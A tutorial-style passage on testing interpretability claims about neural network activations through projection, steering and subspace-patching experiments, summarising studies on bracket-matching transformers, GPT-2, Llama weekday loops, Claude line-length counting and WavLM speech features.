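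Combining several layers can make activation similarity a better guide to output similarity. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, convert each layer's table of similarities into probabilities for a random walk between inputs, in which steps to more similar inputs are more likely. Multiplying the probability tables of several layers gives the probabilities for a walk that takes one step in each layer. CKA or distance correlation can then compare the products from two networks. For the language model SmolLM2, this raised the best correlation with output differences from 0.57 to 0.74. It did not help for BERT, where the combined measures reached only 0.40 and a simpler neighbour-based score reached 0.56.

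The deepest layers worked best for predicting outputs, and layers spread across the network worked best for predicting accuracy. Choosing layers by their results on the same test makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new networks. No measure, old or new, had a correlation above 0.38 with differences in accuracy in the four image networks tested. Results for graphs were mixed. On a separate benchmark, which tested BERT models on language questions unlike their training data, the best correlation with accuracy differences was 0.41.

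## Testing a low-dimensional picture by changing the network

Correlations between activations and outputs can't show that a network's decisions depend on a pattern seen in a plot. To test that, a researcher changes the activations in one layer, lets the later layers run as usual and looks at the output. There are two common ways to do this.

A projection test replaces every activation vector x with the part of it that the plot keeps:

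x̂ = μ + VVᵀ(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector, and the columns of V are the kept directions. The network that runs on these replacements is a simplified proxy for the original. If the proxy and the original give the same outputs on a set of inputs, the kept directions are enough to produce the network's decisions on those inputs.

A steering test adds a multiple of one direction v to the activations x, giving x + αv. If the picture is right, the output should change as predicted, and unrelated outputs should stay the same.

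The toy layer's first principal component fails both tests. As already shown, the later neuron does not respond to any sound when only this component is kept. Moving along the component by adding (−4, 0, 4) turns the activations for "a" into those for "t" but leaves the later neuron at 0. A much smaller move along neuron 2 activates it.

### Balanced brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues used projection tests to check whether a simplified picture still holds for unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The networks had two layers, each with one attention head and activation vectors of 32 numbers. They tested how well the networks predicted the right closing bracket when it came at least 10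 positions after its opening bracket.

An attention head computes two vectors for each token, a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much information the first token takes from the second. Plots of the keys and queries suggested a simple method in which the first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second uses this depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

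Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer in three ways. They projected its keys and queries onto a few directions, found by singular value decomposition on 1,000 training strings. They also replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small number of cluster centres. In the third simplification, one-hot attention, each token receives information only from the token with the highest attention score. This method doesn't depend on any sample of inputs.

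| Test strings | Original network | Projected keys and queries | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures with other bracket types | All correct | Nearly 100% the same predictions with four dimensions | Close match |
| New structures | Almost all correct | Clear departures from the original | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% correct | Clear departures from the original | Slightly more accurate than the original |

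The clustered version also matched the original best on familiar structures. Length doesn't explain this result. The familiar strings had at most 30 brackets, but the proxies also made mistakes on new structures of similar length.

The projected networks generalised worse than the original. Even with eight dimensions, they failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right, so someone who trusted the projection would have underestimated the network. Trusting one-hot attention would have led to overestimating it at greater depths, where the original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but still took too much information from others. One-hot attention rules out that error.

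The plots clearly separated odd depths from even ones. On new structures, when a proxy picked a different bracket from the original, the two brackets were usually an even number of positions apart. This suggests that the few directions the projection kept were enough to tell odd depths from even ones, but not to identify the exact depth.

### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained three copies, each with four layers and four heads per layer, on about 200,000 Java functions. They then simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same among the characters that the original model had predicted correctly.

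The proxies matched the original more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had not seen in training. A paired test gave p ≤ 0.005 at every number of dimensions, although it compared only three trained networks. The proxies showed no such gap on Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in real code other clues indicate which bracket comes next, so damage to an attention head matters less.

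The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. Reducing one head in particular to 16 dimensions left only 75% of predictions for repeated names unchanged in Java, and as few as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to be an induction head, meaning that it finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Averaging over all heads and characters would have hidden most of these changes.

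### Why a projection can fail on new inputs

A projection keeps the directions in which the inputs used to fit it vary, but other inputs may vary in different directions. Suppose a researcher fits PCA to the toy layer using only the vowels. Only neuron 2 varies among them, so the projection keeps neuron 2 and sets neurons 1 and 3 to their vowel averages for every input. It reproduces "a" and "e" without error, so testing it on vowels would not reveal a problem. But it maps the consonant "t", with activations (0, 1, 4), to (4, 1, 0), the activations for "a", and it maps "p" to "e".

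Fitting the projection to more varied inputs solves this problem, but it doesn't help if the important direction has little variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to output an easy and a hard feature. Two principal components were enough to get the easy output right every time, but the hard output stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When the network had more easy features to learn, the hard one moved to even later components and also became difficult to find on t-SNE maps.

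These two causes may work together. If unfamiliar inputs require a feature that is rare or hard to compute, that feature probably has little variance in the training data and is among the first features a projection discards. Friedman and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results but did not test it directly.

### Moving along a feature's direction

Lampinen and colleagues also ran a steering test on this network. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the activations expected when the feature was present and when it was absent. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference for every input in the test set.

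Moving along the easy feature's direction flipped the easy label for every input and changed none of the hard labels. Moving along the hard feature's direction flipped every hard label and didn't affect the easy ones unless the change was extremely large. This is strong evidence that the directions control the outputs as predicted, because the test checked both the label that should change and the one that shouldn't.

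Much smaller changes were enough to flip the hard labels. The two values of the hard feature lie closer together in the layer, as "a" and "e" do in the toy layer. A small shift in activations can therefore have a large effect on the output, so the size of the shift needed is a poor measure of a feature's importance.

Lampinen and colleagues designed the task and knew both features in advance. In most networks, the researcher has to search for the direction, and the search can give misleading results.

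### Changing the output through an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined a more precise form of steering called subspace patching. The researcher runs the network on inputs A and B, then gives B the value that A has along one direction v of length 1:

x_patched = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v

Even if the network now treats B like A, it may not normally store the relevant information along v. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that has three hidden neurons. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. The output therefore always equals x, and the signal travels through neuron 3. Neuron 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input.

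The table shows what happens when the network receives an input of 1 and a researcher patches in values from an input of 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 together, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone doesn't change the output, but patching their shared direction, v, works perfectly. The two inputs differ by 4/√2 along v, entirely because of neuron 1. Adding that difference along v raises both neurons by 2. This gives neuron 2 an activation that no real input would produce, which changes the output through a route the network doesn't normally use.

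### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using the sentence-completion task from the previous section, in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives something to someone. To answer "Mary", the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used an automated search to find a direction that, when patched from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, would make the model prefer the wrong name.

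They searched the hidden layer of an MLP that, according to an earlier study, hardly contributes to this task. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The percentages show how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
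|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP combines 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on anything later. Most of the patch's effect disappeared without the part of the direction that lay in these dimensions. Replacing all the MLP's activations even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects, as they should if the model really uses that direction. (The disconnected part there is the part that three attention heads, which an earlier study identified as choosing the name, cannot read.)

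When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could find a direction in it that was even more effective to patch. A successful patch is therefore weak evidence that training put the information there.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that the patches reveal real facts about how a network represents information, and that the test for a disconnected part can reject a direction that everyone accepts.

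Their example is neuron 3 of the small network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so neuron 3 loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

This result depends on the length of the remainder. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So the example doesn't show that the test rejects good directions, but the test also can't identify bad ones in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer swaps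 the two directions.

The criticisms of the GPT-2 experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the percentage used in the table can also be misleading. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the preference disappears but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so a part that halves the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

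Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, which made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The search used one pair of facts at a time, so it could find a direction that simply produces one chosen answer. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentence patterns.

Both groups found that the direction in the residual stream changes the answer in about 70% of cases or more, and the one in the MLP in about 4%. They mostly disagree about how to describe these results. Either way, someone testing a plot can conclude from a successful patch that a direction can control the output, but needs further tests to establish that the network normally uses it.

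### A loop of weekdays

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested curves visible in PCA plots of Llama 3.1 8B's activations. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations over all questions with the same answer. In the plot, the seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week.

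The researchers reduced the activations to 64 principal components and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activations with points along this curve, for example from Monday to Thursday, and tracked the probabilities of the answers. For comparison, they also used points along a straight line between the same two days.

Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model normally produces, with lower values meaning more natural outputs:

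| Task | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curve did 2.8 times better. This is partly by construction, because a curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which naturally produce those answers, and the straight line does not.

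Working backwards from outputs to activations avoids some of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a natural sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the fitted curve fairly closely for weekdays, months and letters (R² of 0.75 to 0.78) and less closely for ages (0.47). For straight lines, R² was between 0.23 and 0.42. The search covered only the first 32 principal components, so it could not have found routes outside them.

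These results are good evidence that the model's output depends on the position along the loop, but weaker evidence that the model uses the loop to calculate the answer, because layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model. Activations there may mostly reflect an answer that earlier layers have already computed.

The steering test in the addition study by Wen and colleagues has the same limitation. They moved final-layer activations between the groups for two neighbouring digits. Shifts of about −0.1 and 0.3 changed the predicted digit for activations near the boundary, while activations well inside a group needed shifts of about −0.5 and 0.5. These results fit the map, but any final layer that separates two answers would give similar results.

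### Line lengths and speech sounds

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, intervened much earlier in a model. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which requires counting characters. They averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, and six principal components explained 95% of the variance in these averages. In the first three components, the averages formed a helix-like curve.

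Gurnee and colleagues set these directions to zero in one early layer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Zeroing them greatly affected predictions only when the next token was a line break. They also took a sentence that was 42 characters into its line and replaced its average activations with those for other character counts. Changing only the six components was enough to change whether the model started a new line. They warn that directions found by PCA may also carry other information, so removing them can have unrelated effects. This is less of a concern here because the damage was mostly limited to line breaks.

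The shape may not hold outside the range used to find it. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealised helix fitted a language model's activations well for counts from 20 to 150 (R² of 0.69) but poorly for counts from 20 to 300 (0.18).

For speech, researchers can turn changed activations back into sound. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, subtracted the average activations of voiceless consonants, such as "p", from those of voiced ones, such as "b". They added multiples of this difference to the activations for single sounds in WavLM's last layer, then used a separate network, a vocoder, to produce the audio. They did the same for seven other properties, including nasality and lip rounding. They altered 3,000 TIMIT recordings for each property, and the acoustic measurements for all eight changed in the direction that phonetics predicts.

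Anyone can listen to the result, which is an advantage over a spectrogram. But the vocoder was trained separately to turn activations into sound, so the test shows that the activations contain the information in a usable form, not that WavLM itself uses these directions to produce its outputs.

### An order of work

For a pattern first seen in a plot, a careful analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Write down which outputs should change if the pattern matters, and which should stay the same.
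2. Set aside test inputs before fitting the projection, including kinds that are missing from the data used for fitting.
3. Replace the activations with their projections and compare the outputs with the original's, separately for each kind of input and for several numbers of components.
4. Move the activations along the direction or curve in small steps, staying within the range of real activations where possible, and record both sets of outputs from step 1.
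5. Repeat step 4 with random directions and shifts of the same length, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does for directions that separate languages. If these have the same effect, the original direction isn't special.
6. Check whether the network normally uses the direction. Remove any part that later layers cannot read, see whether real inputs differ along the rest, and compare the effect with that of patching the whole layer.
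7. Repeat the steering test on the inputs set aside in step 2, and if possible on another trained copy of the network, finding the direction again in that copy.
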